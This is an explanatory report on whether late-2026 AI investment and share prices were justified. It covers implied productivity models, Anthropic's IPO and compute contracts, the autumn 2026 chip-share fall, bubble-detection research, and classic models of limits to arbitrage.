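AI productivity thus has to rise 2.7-fold to justify the spending. Because the AI sector initially makes up only 3.1% of the economy, raising its output by about 170% adds a little over 5% to total output. That is still several times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over a decade.

The larger growth figures depend on two more jumps of the same size, which could happen in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter give each a 50% chance, which produces three scenarios. For investors with a risk aversion of 3, the table also shows the safe real interest rate after 2030, when the chance of another jump has fallen to 4% a year.

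| Scenario | Probability | Added output by 2030 | AI share of output | Safe real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an AI boom | | | 3.1% | 3.63% |
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 3.81% |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 4.00% |
| Singularity: two more | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 4.18% |

The paper's introduction gives growth in the singularity scenario as roughly 40 percentage points, but its results give 58.2, which is consistent with the other figures reported there. In those results, the rest of the economy still produces 96.9 out of an original 100 and makes up 61.3% of the new total, so the new total must be about 158. The figure in the introduction is probably the AI share of output, 38.7%, mistaken for growth.

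Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. The 50% chances represent maximum uncertainty, and neither capital spending nor share prices imply them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as extreme cases. It adds that the paper models AI's benefits but not its possible harms.

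Wachter and Wachter derive the 4% chance from the stock market's dividend yield. The S&P 500 yielded 1.06% in May 2026, and they assume that investors want a real return of about 8%. Dividends would then have to grow 7% a year forever, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces about that much growth on average. But American companies also return a lot of money to shareholders by buying back shares. If total payouts were 3% of share prices, the required growth would be 5% and the yearly chance about 3%. The method also treats the whole stock market's growth as if it were the AI sector's.

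### Why the safe rate hardly moves

Even the singularity scenario raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point. As in the simple model of bond prices, the effects of higher expected growth and greater uncertainty partly cancel out, and the years without a jump largely determine a safe bond's value. With a risk aversion of 6, the increase is about a quarter of a point. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could reduce the rise in US government bond yields by another 0.2 to 0.4 points.

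The effect on shares is larger in the long run. If AI eventually became the whole economy, the extra return investors require for holding shares would rise by about three percentage points. In the moderate scenario, it would hardly change.

These rates apply only after 2030. During the two years with a 50% chance of a jump, the same formula adds about 2.5 points to the one-year rate, even if AI makes up only 8% of the economy. Averaged over the life of a ten-year bond, that would add about half a point to its yield. Real yields of around 3% are therefore consistent with the beliefs behind the data-centre boom. Bond yields come closest to ruling out growth of 30% a year, but even the singularity scenario adds less than 7% a year to growth between 2024 and 2030.

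### Managers may be wrong or racing

The calculation infers the productivity jump that managers must expect, and they may be mistaken. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers turned out to need. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, slides from May, Wachter and Wachter (2026) conclude that either the boom arrives or AI investment is the largest misallocation of capital in history. They therefore call the implied jump an upper bound on the true one.

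Managers could also overinvest even if they are right about the technology, because each firm may build enough to serve most of the market when only one can win that much. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor, and find implied jumps ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Firms in such a race must therefore still expect a big jump, but the race would make the growth figures too high, because much of the losers' capital would be wasted.

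Cheap finance could also explain part of the boom. The method assumes that investors' required return stays the same. If that return fell from 15% to 10%, firms in the model would want about 22% more capital even with no gain in productivity. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make the true jump larger.

Some of their other simplifications also make the estimate too low. They leave out xAI and specialist data-centre companies, and they treat Amazon's warehouses as AI capital in 2022, which makes the expansion look smaller than it was. They assume the firms expanded in 2024, although most of the spending came later. In the slides, moving the expansion to the end of the period raises the implied jump to between 3.4-fold and 5.0-fold.

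Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was forecast spending for 2026 and 2027 when the estimate was made, and no company had published a formal figure for 2027. If the five firms keep 2027 spending at the 2026 level, the implied jump falls to 2.4-fold. Investors can watch the firms' budgets to see whether managers have changed their minds.

### AI shares as insurance

AI share prices may be high even when investors don't expect much growth. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* models AI shares as insurance against a disaster for households. In the model, a small chance of such a disaster is enough to double the shares' price.

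Each year, the model has a small chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25%, and with a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level. Households cannot buy the private stakes of founders and early investors, who gain most, so they buy listed AI shares as the next best protection.

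The table gives the price of each type of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | Ratio if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

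These results are exact, but the paper also contains a shortcut formula. At a 1% chance, the shortcut would price AI shares at about 76 times dividends instead of 26.5. It multiplies AI dividends by 3.2 at every singularity, which is impossible because AI companies already pay 32% of all dividends after the first singularity and cannot pay more than 100%.

In the model, the price doubles even though investors think that nothing will happen in 99 years out of 100, so an analyst who ignored the insurance motive might wrongly conclude that they expected spectacular growth. The motive does not explain how expensive shares are in general, because the S&P 500's price was about 94 times its dividends in May 2026, far above every multiple in the table. It is also unclear how many people buy AI shares as insurance, since those with the most to lose from automation often own few shares. New listings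 offer a partial test of the motive. If households can buy stakes in formerly private companies such as Anthropic, they have less need to bid up the older AI shares, so the premium on those should shrink.

Chen says in the preface that an automated loop of AI agents wrote the rest of the paper from his outline and tests, and that he corrected a handful of errors by hand. Under Proposition 3, households who cannot insure themselves may rationally block AI development even when society would gain. Chen warns that the proposition is wrong as written because it holds only without extinction risk, and that neither he nor the agents testing the paper caught the mistake in time. The share prices in the table do not depend on that proposition.

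### Uncertainty can raise prices too

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that uncertainty about a new technology can also raise share prices without optimistic forecasts, and that these prices later fall even if the technology succeeds.

Growth compounds, so a company gains more value when growth beats expectations than it loses when growth falls short by the same amount. Suppose investors want a 10% return from a company that pays a dividend of $1. If they know that the dividend will grow 5% a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If they think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Average expected growth is 5% in both cases, but uncertainty raises the price by more than half.

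Damodaran's scenarios for Anthropic show the same effect. Shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts, so his worst scenario leaves them with zero instead of −$373 billion. An investor who gave Anthropic a 50% chance of reaching his best scenario and a 50% chance of becoming worthless would value it at about $2 trillion, well above its value in his base scenario.

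As investors learn how fast the company will grow, this extra value disappears. In the example, the share moves from $31.25 to either $12.50 or $50. A fall to $12.50 would look like a bursting bubble, even though $31.25 was a fair price given what anyone knew at the time.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) gives another reason prices can fall even when the news is good. A new technology starts on a small scale, so its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk by owning other assets. If the whole economy adopts it, everyone's income comes to depend on it. Investors can then no longer avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return. In the example with certain growth of 5%, raising the required return from 10% to 12% cuts the price from $20 to about $14. Good news about the technology raises prices at first, but the higher required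 return eventually outweighs it. We can see the boom and crash in railway or internet shares in hindsight, but investors at the time could not have known that the technology would be so widely adopted.

If this is happening with AI, AI shares should move more closely with the rest of the market as the technology spreads. Under Chen's insurance motive, they should instead do well when ordinary households' prospects get worse.

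### Who captures the gains

Every calculation so far has assumed what share of AI revenue becomes profit for a particular firm. A large part of what customers pay AI labs now goes to the owners of computing power. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is running, which it expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is nearly half its October revenue run-rate. It has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Its commitments due by 2030 total more than $450 billion, and about the same amount falls due between then and 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

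These contracts divide the risk between Anthropic and the cloud firms. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic still has to pay for much of the capacity. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* puts the part it broadly cannot cancel at $516 billion. If Anthropic could not pay, the cloud firms would be left with the data centres. New Street expects Anthropic to finance only about 20% of its new computing capacity through 2030, with cloud firms and suppliers paying for most of the rest. Cloud firms therefore earn large revenues from AI, but also own equipment that may last only four years.

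Chip makers have already received most of their money. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, Kiplinger reports, more than three times what Anthropic earned in nine months. But Nvidia's sales depend on how fast its customers expand. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the AI sector's yearly investment falls to $441 billion after 2030, less than half the estimate for 2027, even though AI output is much higher than before the boom. Chip makers could therefore lose sales even if AI works as well as managers now believe.

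Customers gain whatever AI is worth to them beyond what they pay, and competition between labs increases their share of that value. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) notes that some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models in the third quarter. He expects margins of about 40% on the best models but 10% on mass-market ones. At a 10% margin, Anthropic would need $1.2 trillion of revenue in 2030 to justify its flotation price.

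The industry as a whole also has to find enough customers. Kiplinger cites an estimate by The Economist that AI will need about $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn ordinary returns. That is nearly 9% of all wages in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the AI sector produces only about $2 trillion a year. The comparison is rough because revenue and output are different measures, but it suggests the AI sector would have to grow larger than in that scenario for the planned data centres to earn ordinary returns.

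Outside shareholders have little power over how Anthropic uses its profits. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the company does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. Anthropic also plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

At today's 21% tax rate, the US government would receive about $25 billion of the $120 billion operating profit in the worked example, but governments could take much more. Anthropic's prospectus lists special taxes on AI among its risks. Chen's model suggests why governments might impose them. In his most extreme case, the economy grows tenfold but ordinary households consume half as much as before. If the government taxes the AI owners' gains at 30%, households end up with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if more than a quarter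 of the revenue is wasted. Investors who expected such transfers would pay less for AI shares because of the tax and because households would no longer need the shares as insurance.

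## How AI share prices have moved with the news, 2022 to December 2026

Chip shares more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, then lost almost half their value in two months. Critics say investors noticed AI too late and then paid far too much for AI shares.

### From ChatGPT to the October 2026 peak

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 24 May 2023, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of about $11 billion, over 50% more than analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% the next day. By autumn 2025, AI-related shares had accounted for 75% of the S&P 500's return and 80% of its earnings growth since ChatGPT's release, according to a JP Morgan strategist quoted in TechRadar's *Alarms bells ring as Bank of England warns of ‘sharp market correction’*.

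AI shares recovered from two setbacks in 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones. In April, President Trump's tariffs caused a short, severe fall across the whole market.

Warnings of a bubble were common a year before the peak. In October, Fortune (2025) described how AI companies' investments in one another were blurring the line between revenue and equity. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that by December the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had voiced alarm, and even Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman had acknowledged a bubble. Investors who sold chip shares at the end of that year missed a rise of about 140% in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (PHLX), which tracks large chip companies. On 4 December 2026,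 after the crash, the index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year.

AI shares also slumped in July 2026. Afterwards the trading firm Citadel bought a large part of the listed shares held by Situational Awareness, a leveraged AI fund (IBTimes UK, *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*, 2026). The market was at a record again by early October, but AI firms' gains were making up for declines in finance, health care and consumer companies (Rao, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*, 2026).

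### The fall since October

Nvidia's shares hit a record high on 6 October and had nearly halved by late November, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. They then recovered a little, closing 34% below the record on 1 December, but fell on each of the next three days. The table shows how far prices were below their peaks, with the figures for 4 December estimated from daily price moves.

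| | End of November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 45% | About 45% |
| Nvidia | Nearly 40% | About 41% |
| Oracle | 70% | At least 70% |
| S&P 500 | 6% | 7% |

Oracle peaked in autumn 2025, a year earlier than the others. The S&P 500 fell much less because most of its companies have little to do with AI.

Most of the losses came in November. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes them to circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and strong gains by Democrats in the midterm elections. Members of Congress were also asking whether Nvidia's chips had reached China despite export controls. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI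 worries* (2026). Some of Nvidia's fall therefore reflects its own problems, but investors were selling other AI shares too. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that Oracle lost 9.5% that day and several data-centre companies more than 11%, while most shares outside technology rose.

### Anthropic's first weeks

Anthropic began trading in the middle of this fall, on 19 November.

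| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Flotation price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Highest price of the day | $115.10 |
| 25 November | Lowest price since the flotation | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 |
| 1 December | Close | $110.76 |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 |
| 4 December | Close | About $126 |

The revenue that Anthropic would need in 2030 to justify its share price rose by half in just over two weeks. Its prospects cannot have changed that much, but few of its shares are available to trade. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that the company will join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December and that JPMorgan expects index funds to buy more than $12 billion of its shares as a result, whatever the price. That is about a tenth of the shares sold in the flotation. Existing shareholders may be free to sell up to 303 million shares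 from 15 December, which would add to the supply by more than a quarter of the number sold in the flotation. Joining an index does not guarantee a gain. When SpaceX joined the same index in July, its shares lost almost 7% that day, as Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) notes.

Anthropic's shares rose on 4 December while Nvidia's and Oracle's fell sharply, which suggests that investors were not simply giving up on AI. Some may have decided that Anthropic was winning customers from OpenAI. Others may have bought Anthropic early to sell to the index funds, so its share price is weak evidence of what investors believe about AI.

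### Better AI, lower share prices

On the day of Nvidia's record, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On 26 October its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. It was probably the best month AI research had ever had, but chip shares had fallen 45% by the end of November.

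Good news should raise a company's share price only if it leads investors to expect larger profits than they did before. A mathematical proof can be a great scientific achievement but bring in almost no money. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the shortfall to a muted response to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

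Competition can also pass the gains to customers. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, after an internal model had found the main algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. When two laboratories reach the same result within days of each other, investors learn that the technology is powerful but that neither company has much of a lead. A lead that rivals cannot easily copy, which investors call a moat, lets a company charge high prices for years.

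Borrowing has also become more expensive. The ten-year US Treasury yield was about 5% in early December, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again within days. Higher rates hurt AI companies more than most because their largest profits are expected far in the future and they have to borrow to earn them. But rates cannot explain every fall in AI shares, which also fell on 4 December, when Treasury yields dropped.

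Technical news moves prices quickly when investors can see who gains or loses. On 3 December, after large technology firms jointly urged a faster switch to stronger encryption, three cybersecurity companies each rose more than 13% and the cryptocurrency company Strategy lost over 15%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*. It is much harder to tell which companies will gain from a new mathematical proof. This may be why Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual moves in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around major model releases.

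### Were investors too slow?

The case that investors underreacted relies on what was public in 2022 and 2023. Anybody could try ChatGPT, and researchers had shown that models improve predictably with more computing power. From those facts, an investor could have foreseen that demand for Nvidia's chips would soar. Yet six months after ChatGPT's release, analysts' forecasts for Nvidia were still far too low.

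Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, investors were telling companies apart by their exposure to AI. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimates, for each listed US company, how much of its employees' work generative AI could affect, then compares the share prices of companies with high and low exposure. After the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed, which adds up to roughly 4 percentage points over ten trading days.

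The 4% gap is far smaller than the gains that followed, but the largest of those gains went to companies that supply AI. The study measures which companies might use AI to do their employees' work, so it shows that investors reacted, but not whether they reacted enough to chipmakers' prospects.

Those prospects were less obvious than they now seem. Nvidia's later profits depended on a few technology companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The five firms that Wachter and Wachter studied spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. To foresee those profits, an investor in early 2023 had to predict both that AI would improve and that these firms would change their spending plans.

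Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the right company. Oracle looked like an obvious winner from AI in 2025, when cloud companies were signing very large contracts. On 4 December 2026 its shares were at their lowest in more than three years, so anyone who had bought in that period and still held them had lost money, before dividends. A fair test of whether markets were slow would use a list of AI shares written in 2022, including those that later failed.

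Analysts' large error in May 2023 makes it plausible that chip shares underreacted somewhat. It is much weaker evidence that public information justified chip share prices in 2025, let alone in October 2026.

### Did they overshoot?

The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI shares were in a bubble, though he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble twenty years ago. He does not trust himself to forecast AI revenue, so he uses the "Buffett indicator", the total market value of US shares divided by GDP. At the end of September 2026 it was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com boom. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the indicator's rise in recent years. If the indicator returned to its 2019 level, shareholders would lose about $25 trillion, or 80% of GDP.

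Krugman considers two justifications for such a high ratio. AI could make the economy grow much faster, or it could shift income from workers to owners of capital. He notes that productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average, but accepts that both changes might happen. He doubts that today's leading companies would keep the profits even then, because open-weight Chinese models offer most of the performance of the best models at a fraction of the cost.

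The moat argument is stronger than the Buffett indicator. The indicator compares the market value of American companies, which reflects their worldwide profits, with American output alone. It also rises when a large private company such as SpaceX joins the stock market, even if no share has become more expensive. A high reading can mean that investors expect a lot, but they might be right.

Defenders of the boom reply that profits rose too. By late September 2026, earnings in the US technology sector had grown so fast that shares had become cheaper relative to earnings even as their prices rose, according to *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* (O'Mahony, 2026). On 1 December the S&P 500 was 8% higher than at the start of the year but cost about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2023. Analysts must therefore have raised their earnings forecasts by more than 8%.

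As O'Mahony's title suggests, though, the earnings may not last, and a share can look cheap relative to this year's earnings shortly before they collapse. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost their maker $40 billion to produce, the chipmaker reports a $60 billion profit at once. If the chips last four years, the cloud company reports a cost of only $25 billion a year. The two companies' combined profits therefore rise by $35 billion in the first year, even if nobody has yet paid for any AI. If the cloud company buys no chips the next year, the chipmaker's $60 billion profit disappears and the cloud company still reports the $25 billion cost.

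Circular financing adds to the problem. When a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, part of the chipmaker's revenue began as its own money. The sale is real, but it is poor evidence that customers are willing to pay for AI.

### The "Crying Wolf" study

In *Crying Wolf*, Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis tried to detect bubbles by using language models to read 795,964 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013. About 468,000 of these discussed financial markets substantially, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The language models scored each article for signs of speculation, such as warnings from regulators, worries about valuations and descriptions of euphoric markets. The researchers then compared the scores with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries and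 used three statistical models to turn the scores into probabilities.

One of the study's three models estimated a 97% probability that the US stock market was in a bubble in September 2026. The other two estimated about 40%, and the simple average of all three is about 59%. Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah*, a Serbian report on the study, lists the first model's estimates for earlier episodes: 89% for the Barings crisis of 1889, 92% for the dot-com bubble in 2000 and 97% for 2007.

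The index also detects bubbles only modestly well. newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the research, reports that if we pick one month from a bubble and one from normal times, the index is higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Historians usually call a boom a bubble only after it has crashed, so the 22 cases may leave out booms that looked just as wild but ended well.

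Language models are trained on text about the crash of 2000, so they may rate an article from 1999 as more alarming than a reader would have at the time. This could make the method look better on past bubbles than it will be on new ones.

The 97% figure is not the chance of a crash either. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but such collapses followed only 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings were more informative. The Nasdaq's returns over the one and two years after them were significantly lower, even after controlling for valuations and interest rates, though the long slump after 2000 may account for much of this. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, advise business leaders to prepare for a crash. This is a sensible precaution, but the study does not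 show when one will come.

Other research suggests that warnings usually come too early. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, summarises work by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on US shares that at least doubled within six months and later lost half their value. Yahoo was typical. Journalists were most likely to call it a bubble about a year before its price peaked, and by the time it burst such articles were only about half as common. The warnings about AI in autumn 2025 fit this pattern. Those of September 2026 do not, as they came just before the peak. Capital Economics, an advisory firm, also came close in the middle of that month. Its best guess was that the bubble would start to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*

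### Why neither a boom nor a crash proves a mistake

Suppose a share will be worth $100 if AI succeeds commercially and $10 if it does not. Ignoring interest and risk, its fair price depends only on the probability of success:

| Probability of success | Fair price |
|---|---|
| 10% | $19 |
| 80% | $82 |
| 40% | $46 |

If good news raises the probability from 10% to 80%, the price more than quadruples. If bad news then cuts the probability to 40%, the price falls by 44%, about as much as chip shares have fallen since their peak. Investors in this example never made a mistake. A critic of the boom who thinks real investors did would have to show that, given what they knew at the time, they were too confident in early October. Someone who thinks markets were slow would have to show that they were not confident enough in 2022.

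Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, studied industries whose shares had risen sharply, and counted a fall of at least 40% within two years as a crash. When an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, the chance of a crash was about one in five. It was just over half at 100 points and about four in five at 150. When chip shares peaked, they had beaten the S&P 500 by well over 100 points in nine months, so a crash was likely by this measure.

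Fama had demanded a systematic way to predict the end of a bubble, which these figures partly provide. However, Greenwood and colleagues found that average returns after a sharp rise were not unusually low, because the industries that escaped a crash often kept rising. Investors who avoided every booming industry would have escaped many crashes but earned no more on average. The researchers also found that volatility and heavy issuance of new shares, among other features, helped identify the booms most likely to end in a crash.

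## Why better-informed investors may fail to correct the price

Suppose some investors knew in 2022 that chip shares were too cheap, or in September 2026 that they were too expensive. They might still fail to correct the price, because trading on that knowledge takes money and can lose a lot of it before it pays off. Defenders of market efficiency expect such investors to trade until the price is right. Textbooks call this arbitrage, which they define as buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset, or a very similar one, where it is expensive, with no risk and no money of one's own. Economists call the obstacles that real trades face limits to arbitrage.

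### Clients who leave at the worst moment

People who understand a market well usually invest other people's money. Their clients cannot evaluate the strategy, so they judge the manager by recent returns. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how this affects prices.

Their model has three dates. In one of their numerical cases, scaled up here, an asset is worth $1,000 million. Fund managers know this from the start, and everyone else learns it at the third date. At the first date, pessimistic traders would push the price down to $700 million without the managers' buying. The managers spend all their $200 million on the asset, which raises the price to $900 million.

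At the second date the pessimism deepens, and without the managers the price would be $600 million. For every 1% that the managers lose, their funds shrink by 1.2%, because some clients leave. The price p and the managers' remaining funds F then depend on each other:

p = 600 + F

F = 200 × (1.2 × p/900 − 0.2)

The solution is in the middle column. The last column shows what would happen if clients made good the managers' losses instead.

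| | First date | Second date | Second date, losses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' funds | $200m | $164m | $200m |
| Price | $900m | $764m | $800m |
| Return from holding until the third date | 11% | 31% | 25% |

The pessimists' demand fell by $100 million, but the price fell by $136 million. Managers had to sell about 4% of their holding just as the reward for keeping it nearly tripled. Their clients are acting reasonably, because they cannot tell whether losses come from bad luck or a bad manager.

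Fear of withdrawals also affects prices before any withdrawals occur. If managers in this example think deeper pessimism is more than 35% likely, they hold back some cash. At a 50% likelihood, they invest only $174 million at the first date, and the price starts at $874 million.

A fund can protect itself with a lock-up, a contract that stops clients from withdrawing for a set period. Shleifer and Vishny note that clients dislike being stuck with a manager who may be bad, and that lenders can usually demand repayment before the lock-up ends. Borrowing contributed to forced sales by the AI fund Situational Awareness in 2026. A later model in *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* suggests that lock-ups only partly solve the problem. In that model, the average new manager gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and those who survive the first year still give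 up 0.80 points. An AI researcher who leaves a laboratory to start a fund would be in a similar position, with a short record and a strategy that few clients can check.

This obstacle is probably weaker for Nvidia than for an obscure bond. Many kinds of investor follow Nvidia closely, and some, such as wealthy individuals, have no clients to lose. Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough such investors could undo the effect, but they doubt that outsiders will step in when a specialised market is in trouble.

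### Each trader waits for the others

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents a model in which a share price can stay too high even though informed traders together have enough money to correct it. The price keeps growing quickly after growth in the share's fundamental value has slowed. Traders notice this one after another, without knowing whether they are among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size.

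A trader who sells too early misses the remaining gains, and one who sells too late is caught in the crash. She does best to stay invested as long as

h < (g − r)/β

where h is her estimate of the yearly rate at which crashes occur, g is the growth rate of the price, r is the riskless interest rate and β is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. Suppose the price is growing 30% a year, the riskless rate is 5% and a crash would cut the price by 40%. The threshold is then 0.25/0.40, or 0.625 a year, which is about 5% a month. A trader who is certain that the share is overpriced should still hold it if she thinks the chance of a crash next month is only 3%.

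If traders learn of a bubble at sufficiently different times, their selling never bursts it, and it grows to its maximum size even though they have all long known about it. News can end it earlier by prompting traders to sell at the same time, so a minor announcement may cause a large fall. The reaction to reports of Nvidia's late filing in December 2026 could be an example, but a late filing can also be a good reason in itself to sell.

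The incentive to wait depends on the price rising fast. It could help explain why informed investors held chip shares in the summer of 2026, but not why they would hold government bonds they think are overpriced, because those bonds were not producing large gains.

### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, should be among the investors best able to trade against a bubble. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It takes the managers from lists published before 1998, so the sample does not favour those who later did well. It defines technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative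 to sales.

| | Technology shares in hedge funds' US share holdings | Technology shares in the whole US market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (Nasdaq peak) | 31% | 21% |

The filings leave out short positions, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore also estimated the funds' exposure from their monthly returns. They found that short positions did not cancel out the technology holdings. Even funds that specialised in short selling made no particular bet against technology until the second half of 1999, and they managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund assets.

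The managers' timing suggests that they did more than simply favour technology shares. They owned 0.54% of a typical technology company in the quarter before its share price peaked, and had cut this to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. The technology shares they held beat similar shares by about 4.5% over the following quarter, though with only twelve quarters of data, luck could have produced much of that gain. The managers in the sample held only about 0.3% of all US shares, so they can hardly have caused the boom and could not have ended it alone.

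Two of the largest managers took opposite positions on technology. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. In the last quarter of that year, clients withdrew about 25% of the assets in one of its main funds, although Tiger had just doubled the required notice to six months. Robertson announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, the month of the Nasdaq peak. Soros Fund Management raised the proportion of its holdings in technology from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999 and attracted new money, but lost heavily when prices fell. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000.

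Tiger's closure fits Shleifer and Vishny's model, and the behaviour of the other funds fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's. An investor who thought AI shares were overpriced in early 2026 could have followed either example. Following Tiger would have meant missing a doubling of chip shares, and following the other funds would have required selling around the start of October.

### When pessimists cannot sell

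An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can act on that view only by selling. If she doesn't own the share, she has to sell it short, and if nobody will lend her one, her opinion does not affect the price. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that optimists set prices when pessimists cannot sell short. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) gives a simple version of his argument.

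Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ. All of them dislike risk, so they hold all the available shares only if the price is below their average estimate by some discount D, which is proportional to the number of shares. With free short selling, the price is μ − D. If short selling is impossible and opinions differ enough (κ is greater than D), the price is

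p = μ + κ − 2√(κD)

Suppose investors' estimates range from $60 to $140 and D is $10. The price is $90 with short selling and $100 without it. If only 6% of the shares can trade, D falls to 60 cents. The price is then about $99 with short selling, but without it the price is $130 and only the most optimistic eighth of investors own the share. If the other shares later become available, the price falls back to $100 even though no investor's estimate has changed.

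Buyers may pay even more than their own estimate. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100. A year from now, each group will have revised its estimate to either $80 or $120, with equal chances and independently of the other. The owner can then keep the share or sell it to the other group. At least one group will value it at $120 three times out of four, so on average it will be worth

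0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = $110

to whoever values it most. Ignoring interest, both groups will pay $110 today for a share that they think is worth $100. In Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, the groups keep disagreeing because each trusts its own information too much. Such a market should have very heavy trading, and the dot-com boom did. Internet shares made up 6% of the US market's value but 20% of its trading volume.

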